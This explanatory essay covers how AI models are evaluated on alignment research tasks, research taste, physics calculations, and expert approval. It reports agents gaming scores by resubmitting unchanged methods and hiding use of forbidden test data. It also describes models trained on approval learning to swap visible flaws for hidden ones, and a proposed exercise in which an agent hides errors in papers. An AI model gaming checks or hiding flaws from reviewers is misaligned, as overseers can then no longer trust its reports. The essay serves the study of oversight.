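Some tasks in AI safety research have good measurements, while others depend on expert judgement. Two Anthropic studies from August 2026 show how differently models perform on the two kinds of task.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, flattery and making things up, and each had three to five tests that a program could score. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them out and saw the scores. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

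share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Each method's score is the geometric mean of its results on the tests, which favours methods that work on all of them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gets 30%, rather than the ordinary average of 50%, and one that closes none of the gap on one test gets zero. Methods also had to leave the model's general abilities intact. The best methods scored from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw.

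The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, but they couldn't see a score and try again. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap after trying more than 150 methods, while the human researchers closed 20%. This suggests that agents can search very effectively when something measures their progress, but it doesn't suggest that their first ideas are better than people's.

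The agents still needed supervision even though their work was scored. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some hid their use of forbidden test data. People had also decided beforehand what counted as deception and how to test for it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three similar projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, warns that such scores often fail to measure what the task was meant to achieve. Each run there produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression.

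The second study tested whether models can tell which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterwards, when a researcher reported strong confidence, they agreed with the other pair 68% of the time.

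For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal as that researcher 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, which is narrowly above chance given a margin of error of about ten points. The other models did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

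Some of the models' errors have little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their results by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

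TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals, so the difference between 77% and 60% doesn't measure the gap between human and machine judgement. Keeping only confident, clear-cut choices makes the labels more consistent, but it also keeps any mistake that the researchers share. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong. The low scores are still informative, since nothing suggests that models choosing at random have better judgement than the experts. A future model that scored 77% could probably replace another researcher's opinion, but the test couldn't show whether that opinion was right.

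### When the model corrects the key

In physics, models have already exposed mistakes by the experts testing them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers so that the published answer no longer applied. One problem moved a published calculation from five dimensions to four, and two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas, a sign that they were relying on the published version.

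OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 questions right when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 per question. The researchers had first marked several of these 49 answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had written the solutions, the experts found subtle errors in their own work, and in every case the corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

If the researchers had trusted their key, they would have underestimated the model. A developer who trained a model on that key would have taught it to repeat the experts' errors. Flawed keys are not rare. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the step labels that OpenAI collected for its mathematics scorer.

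Rechecking the answer key when a strong model disagrees with it takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile. It won't find errors that the model and the expert share, because their answers match and nobody looks again. It also works only if someone can settle the dispute. The physicists could redo a calculation to see who was right, but two people who disagree about public trust in 2056 have no comparable way to check.

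Astra's score is little evidence of an ability to choose what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues have the impression, which they can't quantify, that agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. As of October 2026, they knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by agents working alone. That fits the contrast between the two Anthropic studies.

### What approval is worth after training

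When none of these tests applies, developers can still ask experts to read the model's work and say whether they approve of it. Their judgments are reasonable evidence about a system that has never trained on approval. Suppose half of a model's reports are sound, and the experts approve 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. An approved report then has a 75% chance of being sound.

Now suppose developers reward the model for approval. It can raise its reward by fixing flaws or by replacing flaws that reviewers notice with flaws that they don't. If it does only the second, half of its reports are still sound, but reviewers might now approve 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the flawed ones. The approval rate has risen from 60% to about 93%, which looks like great progress, but an approved report has only a 51% chance of being sound.

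Real training would probably do some of both. If it raised the share of sound reports to 80%, an approved report would have an 81% chance of being sound. The reports would be much better than before, but the reviewers' approval would raise the chance that a report is sound by only one percentage point. A developer can't tell these two cases apart from the approval rate alone, because it is above 90% in both.

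Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all miss the same things. New reviewers from the same field have probably learned to look for the same mistakes, which are the ones training has removed. The same effect appeared with a machine judge, which gave the model trained on medical rubrics higher scores while the model's factual correctness got worse.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect this in AI research. Agents make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because people seldom make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry. If agents begin to design the measurements as well, a flaw that reviewers miss in a measurement will affect all later research that relies on it.

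Bowkis and colleagues propose a two-team exercise to find out which kinds of error reviewers miss. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and the other looks for them with AI help. Researchers could then stop relying on approval for the kinds of error that reviewers miss. But the agent can only hide errors it thinks of, and training on approval can produce errors that no person or agent has thought of, because it reinforces whatever reviewers approve.
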